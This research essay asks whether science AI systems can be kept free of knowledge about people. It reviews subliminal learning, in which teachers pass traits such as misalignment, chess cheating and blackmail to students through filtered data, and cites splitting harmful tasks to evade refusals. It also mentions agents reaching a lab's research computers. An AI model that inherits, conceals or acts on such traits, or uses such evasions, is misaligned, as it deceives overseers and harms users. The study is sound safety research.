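Suppose an assistant writes a million worked chemistry problems to train a science model. Some mention an impatient manager, and many explanations anticipate where a reader will get confused. A model that learns to continue this text learns a little about people, just as it would from a human author's text. This is open transfer, because the information is in the meaning of the words. In hidden transfer, a reader could find nothing about the trait in the data, but the trait slightly changes which numbers or words the assistant chooses, and a model trained on those choices acquires the trait.

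Filtering training data often fails to stop traits from passing between models, even when the transfer isn't hidden. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training Gemini 3 Flash, before it had become an assistant, on answers to 10,000 general prompts. One version was trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another on the answers that originally came with the prompts. The first expressed more doubt that the year was 2026 and used blackmail more in a contrived test. Removing the 7 per cent of prompts whose answers mentioned a date hardly changed the doubts about the year, but they disappeared when the researchers kept those prompts and had another model answer them. The two Gemini models started from different weights, so Google DeepMind counted the results as evidence against hidden transfer.

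Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found something similar with models from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. Conmy trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the four that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. Llama then denied about 35 per cent of the facts in a test, up from about 1 per cent. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model cut this to about 5 per cent. Conmy suggested that general political content might be responsible.

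Other researchers had reported that a fondness for the United Kingdom or for Catholicism could pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, even after a judge had removed every visible hint of it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, note that later readers often found traces in those answers. In such cases, the preference passed through visible content that the filter had missed. A developer who removes every passage about people from an assistant's chemistry explanations would therefore probably leave some information about people behind. A table of calculated energies has much less room for such information.

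### Learning to like owls from numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described the best-known form of hidden transfer, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student came from the same base model but never saw the instruction about owls. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

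According to Nature Asia, student models trained on the output of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed through computer code. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that filtered step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher had the same effect, while reasoning from aligned teachers did not.

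The researchers also tried students with a different base model. The love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). Cloud told IBM that developers therefore need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings.

The effect also occurs outside language models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the original team's experiment with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. This network, the teacher, had some extra outputs that played no part in its training on digits. A student network with the same starting weights learned to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student acquired some of the teacher's ability to classify digits, even though its training included no digits or labels.

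Results were less consistent with freely downloadable models. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* reported that the original method worked for seven of 18 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning can also change a model's favourite animal by accident. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found such shifts even when the teacher had no preference, so a result is weak evidence without a control like Cloud's.

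One explanation is that a language model has far more words than internal dimensions, so it can't adjust the probability of each word independently. Making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Bau Lab tested the reverse by telling Qwen that it loved a particular number. For 12 of the 18 animals, this made Qwen more likely to name the animal associated with the number as its favourite.

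Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the signal lies in the frequency of the numbers alone in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They drew each number at random according to the teacher's frequencies, ignoring the prompt and the other numbers. These lists retained 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, a family of small language models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another family. The order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must therefore matter more in OLMo.

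### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small training step towards a teacher's outputs, on any inputs, doesn't move the student away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. This holds when the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did.

An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the reason. Its output on questions about numbers is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 1, which also raises its output on numbers to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to produce the teacher's output of 1 on numbers, which raises both weights equally, to ½ each. The student's liking for owls is therefore ½, although its training data didn't mention owls.

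Now suppose the student starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. Its output on numbers is 2, so training lowers both weights by ½ to match the teacher's output of 1. Its liking for owls falls to −½. The same data pushed this student in the opposite direction because it started with different weights.

In a real network, let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error measure of the gap and a learning rate of η, the student's first step is

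s = η JᵀJΔ,

and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the data. If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs also reflects every other difference between them, so the argument fails.

The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the proof does not guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) says that a student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change when the teacher has moved far from the starting point they shared. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect, so experiments must show whether it matters in practice.

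### Does the effect depend on the fine-tuning method?

Most experiments with downloadable models used a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to each weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices whose width, r, is called the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

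Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and was weak at very low and very high ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three different models. If the effect depended on LoRA, a developer could avoid it by using full fine-tuning to train the science model.

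Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, traced the peak to using one learning rate for all ranks, when low ranks need a higher one. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, models trained at the lowest ranks acquired the preference most strongly. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), in which AI agents had independently found the same peak, acknowledges this correction.

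Full fine-tuning needed more data. Feng and colleagues found that, after training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite 3 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for a student trained with LoRA at rank 1. With 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly under full fine-tuning and at every LoRA rank they tested. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect. Their explanation is that a student can memorise a small set, but with many different examples, learning whatever produced them, including the preference, is simpler. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

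Subliminal learning is therefore not just a product of LoRA. This matters for hybrid developers because an assistant can easily write 500,000 examples.

But Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context, and the replies don't refute this. They trained one student model on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same opening, its answers mentioned wolves up to 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when the opening identified it as Qwen. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default opening they had used in training, so their results don't show how strong the preference would be in other settings. A developer who tests a science model under only one opening could easily miss an inherited trait.

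Results on preventing the transfer also conflict. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports a substantial reduction from a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training. Feng and colleagues found that several penalties for changing the model strengthened the transfer. Most of their penalties limited changes to the weights, which might explain the difference, but one limited changes to the outputs and still strengthened the transfer. Nobody has yet found a training setting that reliably prevents the effect.

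### How different do the models have to be?

Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher and student models need a common origin for a trait to pass between them. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The rise in the table is the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

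| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared start, although the theorem assumes one. But the effect without one was small, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when they tried to pass improved letter counting from a Qwen model to NVIDIA's Nemotron.

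Using a student and teacher that come from different models gives less protection against passing on traits when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that traits did not consistently transfer better between pairs that came from the same model. Much of the transfer depended on the probabilities of animal names, which the student could learn from even though the text mentioned no animals. When they removed those names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. A science model that outputs only atomic coordinates has no such words to learn from.

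### Which traits travel together?

A student model may acquire a trait related to its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. For each student, they measured the change in the probability of all 30 answers in its category. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 tests (75.3 per cent), some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. Transfer was strongest within groups of similar traits in all 30 combinations of model, data and training method.

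The same grouping appeared when the teacher models wrote solutions to mathematics problems, Python code or the symbols of chemical elements instead of numbers. Data that look purely scientific can therefore carry an unrelated preference from one model to another with the same base. Someone checking a science model for one known trait of the assistant should also check for similar traits.

A student model sometimes picks up the subject of its teacher's preference but not whether the teacher liked or disliked it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named the cat 42 per cent of the time and students of the cat-haters 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The teacher's attitude did make a difference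 for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers when the teacher loved it and 3 per cent when the teacher hated it.

### From a preference to a human model

A liking for owls doesn't help a system predict what a chemist will believe, so it is not a human model. The student had learned what owls were before the experiment, and the number lists only made it more likely to mention them. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns roughly one fixed adjustment to its internal activity, which imitates the effect of the teacher's instruction. Such an adjustment can make existing knowledge more prominent, but it could hardly supply knowledge of human psychology that the student had never learned.

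Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a new skill could also pass from one model to another. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a tiny random network with 420 weights, a task no model could have seen in earlier training. The teacher then wrote 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed digits and words related to the task from this material. They trained a student with the same base model on what remained. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the tiny network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula.

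The skill is real but partial, and learning it took about 620 examples for each of the tiny network's 420 weights. The student also had to learn from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next words at each position. When it learned from the finished text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content. Knowledge of people would take far more than 420 weights to represent, so hidden transfer is unlikely to build a model of people from nothing.

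Training on a teacher's unrelated answers can strengthen an ability that the student already has. Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after it trained on finished text from a teacher that was good at counting letters, even though the text was unrelated to that task. A science model that is poor at modelling people might improve in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

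A teacher model passes on its willingness to do something more easily than its knowledge. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and had it write 100,000 number lists. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for the next number. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model, even though their training data contained no chess.

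### Three ways of using a model's output

Hidden transfer is strong when the model that wrote the training data has the unwanted trait, and the science model shares that model's starting weights and learns to imitate its output.

| Case | Same starting weights? | Does it imitate the other model's output? | Does the other model have traits concerning people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, trained partly on AlphaFold's predictions | For at most one of the five final models | Yes | No |
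| A prover such as AlphaProof, trained on problems that Gemini translated | No | No | Yes |
| A science model and an assistant with the same base | Yes | Yes, if the assistant writes its example answers | Yes |

AlphaFold 2 is safe because the earlier AlphaFold that made the predictions it trained on had no preferences or knowledge about people to pass on. The digit experiment suggests that hidden transfer could occur between networks of this kind, but the trait passed on would be some quirk in how they predict protein structures. AlphaFold 3's developers also openly used an earlier model's predictions to teach it to draw stretches of protein with no fixed shape as long loops.

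Gemini has many traits and acts as a teacher to a prover like AlphaProof, but the prover has its own weights and doesn't learn to imitate Gemini's writing. It receives Gemini's statements as problems and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. Gemini could still influence it through the choice of problems. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed to a student without the teacher writing anything. The researchers selected the existing answers that best fitted the preference, and the student learned to favour them. AlphaProof's training includes neither step. The human-written text in its early training is a much more likely source of knowledge about people than Gemini is.

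A science model that shares a base with an assistant meets all the conditions for hidden transfer if the assistant also writes the example answers it trains on. This could happen with GPT-Rosalind, which apparently shares a base with OpenAI's general models. Such a model would already have the base's knowledge of people, so hidden transfer would add little knowledge. But it could pass on traits the assistant acquired later, such as a tendency to flatter users or cheat on tests. Deleting every mention of people from the assistant's answers would not reliably keep those traits out.

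## Do shared computers, staff and tools weaken the restriction?

Shared tools weaken the restriction most. When a general assistant can call AlphaFold, the two together can do work that needs both protein structures and knowledge of people, even though AlphaFold itself contains nothing about people. Sharing computers and staff has a weaker, indirect effect, by changing which agents can reach a science system's files and how the company's researchers choose to build the next science system.

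### Chips, and the agents that use them

Sharing chips transfers nothing from one job to the next, and the software that splits a training run across thousands of chips contains no information about people.

Sharing matters more when chips are scarce. A science team that can't get the capacity to train a new network can usually still use the assistant, which the company has already trained and runs for customers. A shortage therefore makes the team more likely to use a system that has a model of people. Running science models can also take a lot of capacity. Anthropic allowed its assistant, Claude, up to $10,000 of computing per target, or about 2,500 hours on an H100, to design proteins with the help of other groups' models (*How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling*, 2026). At that limit, four targets would cost more than AlphaFold 2's final training run.

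A shared cluster also puts a science system's files within reach of any agent that works there. An agent with permission to edit a training job could add human text to the data, or replace the random starting weights with an assistant's. Even if nobody intended harm, an agent told to improve a model's accuracy might make either change because it worked, and nobody could tell from the accuracy figures. In July 2026, agents at one leading laboratory reached the company's own research computers.

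Assistants also rewrite science models with their developers' approval. In just under four weeks, one of Anthropic's internal general models reworked more than 30 open-source models of proteins and other molecules, making them about four times faster on average. The changes affected how the models run, not what they had learned, so the models still contain nothing about people. A developer can check such work by comparing the old and new versions' predictions for the same molecules. This catches ordinary mistakes but could miss a fault that appears only with rare molecules.

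### How staff influence what a company builds

Researchers who have spent a year on an assistant get used to having a language model write their code, produce training examples and grade results. These habits save time, but using the model to produce examples or grade results can bring an assistant's judgements into a science system. A company that rewards people for progress on its assistant also gives them a reason to choose problems the assistant can help with.

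Google's recent science projects fit this pattern. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, is also chief scientist of Google Cloud, the division that sells Gemini to businesses. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias expect the next big advances to come from "general agents" rather than specialised models. They introduce three experimental tools that rely on language models to generate hypotheses, run computational experiments and search the literature.

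Author affiliations have changed too. All but one of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 34 authors worked at DeepMind. The paper on Google's Co-Scientist, a Gemini-based system that proposes hypotheses, has 43 authors from Google, with 15 in its cloud division, 15 at DeepMind and 13 at Google Research.

This doesn't prove that the mixing of staff caused the change. Co-Scientist reads papers and proposes ideas, so it needed a language model whoever built it. C2S-Scale and TxGemma are better evidence because their teams had a choice. Both teams built on Gemma, although networks without language can also learn from gene activity and molecular structures. They had a good reason to use a language model, since scientists like to ask a model for explanations, but the ready availability of Gemma probably made the choice easier.

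DeepMind produced AlphaGenome and moved some of the AlphaFold team to other sciences even as it put increasing effort into Gemini. People who move between teams can evidently still build restricted systems when they have a suitable problem and plenty of physical data. Staff seem to affect the restriction mainly by influencing which problems a company takes up.

### How Co-Scientist works

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that are all Gemini 2.0, each with different instructions.

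1. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints. A *Supervisor* agent divides up the work.
2. The *Generation* agent searches the literature and simulates debates among experts to produce hypotheses.
3. The *Reflection* agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, novelty and safety, with the help of web searches and other tools.
4. The *Ranking* agent runs a tournament. It compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and picks a winner each time.
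5. The *Evolution* agent combines or rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.
6. The *Meta-review* agent summarises the recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. It finally writes an overview for the scientist, who decides what to test.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard system, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B depends on their ratings, R:

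P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

A hypothesis rated 1,600 should therefore beat a newcomer ten times out of eleven. Ratings rose steadily as Co-Scientist spent more computing on a problem. But Gemini picks the winners, so a high rating means that a hypothesis did well in Gemini's comparisons. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the ratings have no independent ground truth, whereas AlphaFold's developers could measure progress against real protein structures. Co-Scientist's tournament selects for arguments that sound right to a reader, which is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about the transit engineers.

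Gemini's unaided judgement was sometimes poor. When the researchers gave the Reflection agent ideas that others had already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

Human experts also compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary models on 11 research goals, ranking the four from best (1) to worst (4). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random rankings would average 2.5, so with only 11 goals the difference could easily be due to chance.

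### What the laboratory found

The laboratory results are better evidence that Co-Scientist is useful. Oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 leading proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. In a study of liver scarring, experts chose three of its proposed targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown liver tissue. Co-Scientist also took two days to propose that certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. This was its top-ranked hypothesis, and it matched a discovery that the researchers who set the question had made but not yet published.

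*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sensibly concludes that such drug results establish only that the system generated candidates supported by cell experiments in settings guided by experts. The experts' part was short but important. In the study of leukaemia drug combinations, a clinician set the goal in less than an hour, and the final review took about three hours. The reviewers chose among proposals that had already been selected for how well they persuaded a reader.

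One proposal shows why the laboratory mattered. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for leukaemia drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence, and it suggested a compound called KIRA6. It predicted that KIRA6 would selectively inhibit leukaemia cells with the FLT3-ITD mutation, and named one such cell line, MOLM-13. The table gives the concentration that halved the viability of each type of cell, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

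| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia, with the mutation) | 1,750 nM |

KIRA6 was 18 times more potent against KG-1a than against the control cells, which Gottweis and colleagues reasonably treat as promising. But MOLM-13, the line the proposal named, was the least sensitive of all, and KIRA6 harmed the control cells at about a tenth of the concentration needed to harm MOLM-13. Co-Scientist had found an active compound but was wrong about which cells it would kill. The proposal contained several pages of fluent reasoning, and its automated review rated the idea plausible, but the experiment exposed the error.

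### AlphaFold as one of Gemini's tools

Co-Scientist can also call AlphaFold. In a demonstration, it proposed changes to OCT4, one of the four Yamanaka factors, to make the protein bind more tightly to DNA. The changes included a new loop in the part that binds DNA. AlphaFold predicted that the altered protein would keep its structure, and Co-Scientist used this result to refine its design. Gottweis and colleagues checked the changes with other protein models, including ESMFold, but say that only further analysis and laboratory work could confirm that they improve binding.

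AlphaFold gets no information about Gemini or the scientist from this exchange. The exchange also makes Gemini more reliable, because language models sometimes produce protein sequences that make no structural sense, and AlphaFold can help catch them.

AlphaFold checks only part of the proposal. Its predictions don't show whether the goal is worthwhile, whether Gemini has described the evidence fairly, or whether Gemini has left out an unfavorable prediction. The scientist sees AlphaFold's contribution through Gemini's report, and a supporting prediction from a famous system may make the rest of that report more convincing than it should be.

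Repeated use creates another problem. As an invented example, suppose that AlphaFold wrongly approves 2 per cent of bad designs. A biologist who submits one bad design gets a false approval 2 per cent of the time. An agent that submits 100 different bad designs and keeps whatever passes has a much higher chance of finding at least one false approval:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

if the errors are independent. The agent needs no wish to deceive anyone. Running AlphaFold again on the surviving design wouldn't help, because the agent selected the design for passing that test. A different model might help, as in the OCT4 demonstration, but models that learned from the same public archive will share some blind spots.

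### The offer to American national laboratories

Google already supplies both kinds of system together for the Genesis Mission. This White House programme aims to double the pace of American scientific discovery within a decade, partly by giving AI to the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Kohli and Lue announced in *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis* that Google would offer Co-Scientist first, with AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and the weather model WeatherNext to follow in early 2026.

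In July 2026 Google announced an additional $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits (Kohli and Narain, 2026, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*). Researchers with Genesis awards would get AlphaEvolve, AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome, WeatherNext and AlphaEarth Foundations, which maps the planet. Tens of thousands of laboratory staff would get a year of Gemini for Government, for management as well as research. At least three of the five science systems, AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, do not need a model of people, but they come in the same package as Gemini, which has one.

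Google's other products make it easier to combine the systems, though laboratories could keep them apart and have people run each one directly. Google's Science Skills bundle connects agents to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database and AlphaGenome. In an early test, Google's own team used it to study a rare genetic disease in minutes instead of hours. Few busy scientists will give up that time saving to keep the systems separate when nobody has asked them to.

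Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies also use Gemini to operate microscopes, which has cut calibration time from more than 90 minutes to about 13. Steven Spurgeon, who leads the work, told Kohli and Narain that this makes it possible to "observe, reason, and decide in real time". Gottweis and colleagues suggest that Co-Scientist could eventually connect to automated laboratories and work in a closed loop, proposing hypotheses, testing them and learning from the results.

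The check that caught the mistake about KIRA6 would change if Gemini chose the experiment, operated the instruments and described the outcome. The cells would still respond the same way, but a scientist who wanted an independent result would have to look at the raw measurements or repeat the experiment without Gemini.

### Claude Science and other people's models

An assistant company can use restricted systems without building them. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Science, an application for researchers. Its general coordinating agent has more than 60 skills and connections to scientific tools, and can start other agents to help it. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) lists three outside models among those tools: Evo 2, which works on DNA, and the structure predictors Boltz-2 and OpenFold3. The agent can also send jobs to a laboratory's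 own computers, from a single GPU to hundreds, and asks permission before using new resources.

A general assistant and specialised science models can do a great deal together. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked. Such work had taken a specialist weeks or months for each target. Claude coordinated open-source models that design proteins and predict their structures, so the results depended on both the assistant and those models.

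OpenFold3's developers released it for anyone to use. Such openness keeps a restricted system available when a company loses interest in it, but also lets any assistant call the system. Funding restricted science in a separate charity or consortium wouldn't prevent this, because the resulting system can be combined with an unrestricted assistant on the day it is released.

### Can the component stay safe by itself?

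A defender of shared tools can reply that sharing doesn't change the restricted system. AlphaFold's weights stay the same when Gemini calls it, and anybody can still test its predictions against experimental structures. The assistant has a model of people whether or not it can use AlphaFold. On this view, a developer should inspect each component separately and let scientists combine them as they like.

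The reply is right that AlphaFold doesn't learn psychology when an assistant calls it. A fault in its predictions also remains a physical fault that an experiment can find. But Kumar and Garrabrant wanted the restriction to let people trust a design that looks good. That reasoning fails once an assistant selects and presents the design, no matter how little AlphaFold knows about people.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It treats safety as a property of a whole system in use, including the people and organisations around it, and dismisses claims that a component is safe if they don't specify a context of use. This goes too far if it means that inspecting components is useless. An investigator who knows that AlphaFold has no model of people knows where to look when a report misleads somebody, although this doesn't establish that the report is safe to rely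 on.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the problem formally. Write cl(A) for everything a system can do, or come to do, if it starts with a set of abilities A. Let *m* be the ability to design working molecules, *p* the ability to write proposals that chemists believe, and *f* the ability to get a laboratory to make something harmful without realising it. If *f* requires both *m* and *p*, then

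cl({m}) = {m} and cl({p}) = {p}, but cl({m, p}) = {m, p, f}.

The two components can do the forbidden thing together, though neither can do it alone. Inspecting each one more closely can't fix this, because neither is faulty. Spera admits that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from public tests of AI agents and found that 42.6 per cent of those that used several tools included a step needing two or more abilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure suggests that combinations are common but doesn't show how often they are dangerous.

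Experiments with language models show the effect more directly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites work in which a combination of models produced code with security holes in 43 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent for models working alone. In another study it cites, models refused about 88 to 96 per cent of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task, but only about 6 to 17 per cent when the researchers split the tasks into innocent-looking pieces and used a separate session for each. A structure predictor can't refuse a request because of its purpose, since recognising a bad purpose requires some knowledge of what people want.

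Franco and Gershenson also prove that no general method can predict whether an agent will run a dangerous program. Suppose an agent runs some program P and then, if P ever finishes, runs a dangerous program Q. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous means predicting whether P finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. The problem arises when an agent can write and run any program. AlphaFold performs a fixed calculation that always ends, so a developer who examines it alone doesn't face this problem, but it returns when a general agent writes programs that call AlphaFold. The proof only rules out a test that works for every agent, so a developer may still be able to make a convincing case that one agent with narrow permissions is safe. Even with limits on an agent's memory and running time, Franco and Gershenson find that a complete check can take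 an impractical amount of computing.

A more practical answer is to record the work, as Claude Science does. Each figure comes with the code that produced it, a description and the full message history, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. A suspicious scientist can therefore see which predictions the assistant ran and which it left out of its report.

People still have to check the assistant's work. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used Claude Science to produce about ten literature reviews, many of them more than 100 pages long. A single review had previously taken his team as long as two years. Reviewer agents checked the citations, and his team is now working with experts to improve those agents. When output grows this much, people tend to have an assistant do the checking too, and it may make the same mistakes as the assistant that did the writing.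 Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, had his group validate Claude Science's results independently. That preserves the kind of check Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, but it takes up some of the time the assistant saved.

### When science speeds up the assistant

A restricted system can also help a company build more powerful assistants, which are the systems that worry people who favour the restriction. AlphaEvolve, which isn't restricted, has already cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, and Kohli and Lue also credit it with improvements to chip design. But a system doesn't need to know any psychology to find faster arithmetic. AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply matrices without a language model, and matrix multiplication is much of the work of training an assistant.

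The effect so far is small. If spending on the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, as it did until 2024, the growth that a 1 per cent saving replaces takes

ln(1/0.99) ÷ ln(2.4) × 365 ≈ 4 days.

A general scientific reasoner of the kind Hubinger proposed could do far more, by designing better chips, cheaper power supplies and faster training methods. Hubinger noted that it couldn't help with alignment, so it could bring forward more capable assistants without making them safer. A company could decline to use it for these purposes, but other companies could still apply any results the company published.

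Cost savings make it harder to keep a restricted system from advancing the general assistant. A restricted system that improved chips or training could pay for itself, as AlphaEvolve does. A protein predictor avoids this danger because it does almost nothing for Gemini's training, but it also has no such savings to justify its budget.

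## Could one developer keep the two apart, and what would it give up?

A developer can keep a narrow science system separate from its assistant without giving up much, because training something like AlphaFold from scratch is cheap. A general scientific reasoner would be harder to separate, because it would probably have to learn from scientific writing, and researchers have so far kept only narrow subjects, such as virology, out of what a language model learns.

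### Training on science alone

The safest method is to train a new network on physical data alone, as with AlphaFold and GNoME. The developer pays the full stand-alone cost, about $20 million for AlphaFold 2, and gives up the abilities of a language model. A structure predictor can't read a paper, explain its answer or work on a problem in another field. The method also needs a large collection of measurements, and in many sciences most knowledge is in prose.

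A possible compromise is a language model trained only on science, and Meta built one in 2022. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on papers, reference works and databases of scientific knowledge, without a general collection of text. Galactica scored 68.2 per cent on a test of equations, against 49.0 for the latest GPT-3 at the time. On a set of hard mathematics problems it scored 20.4 per cent, against 8.8 for PaLM, a much larger Google model. It also beat two general models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, on BIG-bench, a broad set of tasks that go well beyond science.

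These results suggest that a developer can leave out the general web without crippling a model, though the comparison is with models that are now obsolete. But Galactica wasn't a restricted system, because the scientific literature includes psychology and economics, and scientists write papers to convince other scientists. Meta took down the public demonstration after about three days because Galactica wrote false statements in the confident style of a journal article. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a similar fault in the transit design.

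### Filtering out a single subject

A developer could instead start with ordinary text and remove what the model shouldn't learn. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in detail in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trying to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a two-stage filter and trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

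1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for those terms and passed about 92 per cent of documents without further review.
2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the suspicious documents and decided which ones to discard.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every suspicious document, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. Training each model cost about $25,000 to $125,000 on Denain and Wu's assumptions.

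The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They did no better than chance on one version of the dangerous-biology test. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted this fine-tuning after 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models in which the researchers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

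The filter could not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone put in its prompt. A restricted science system would have the same weakness, because scientists give it information about themselves when they explain what they want and why they rejected the last design.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the medical ability of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. Filtering whole documents produced only a thirtyfold gap. The filtered model scored around chance on medical licensing questions and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. Filtering also worked better as models grew,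 which is encouraging for a developer that wants to use it on a large model.

### Are people a subject?

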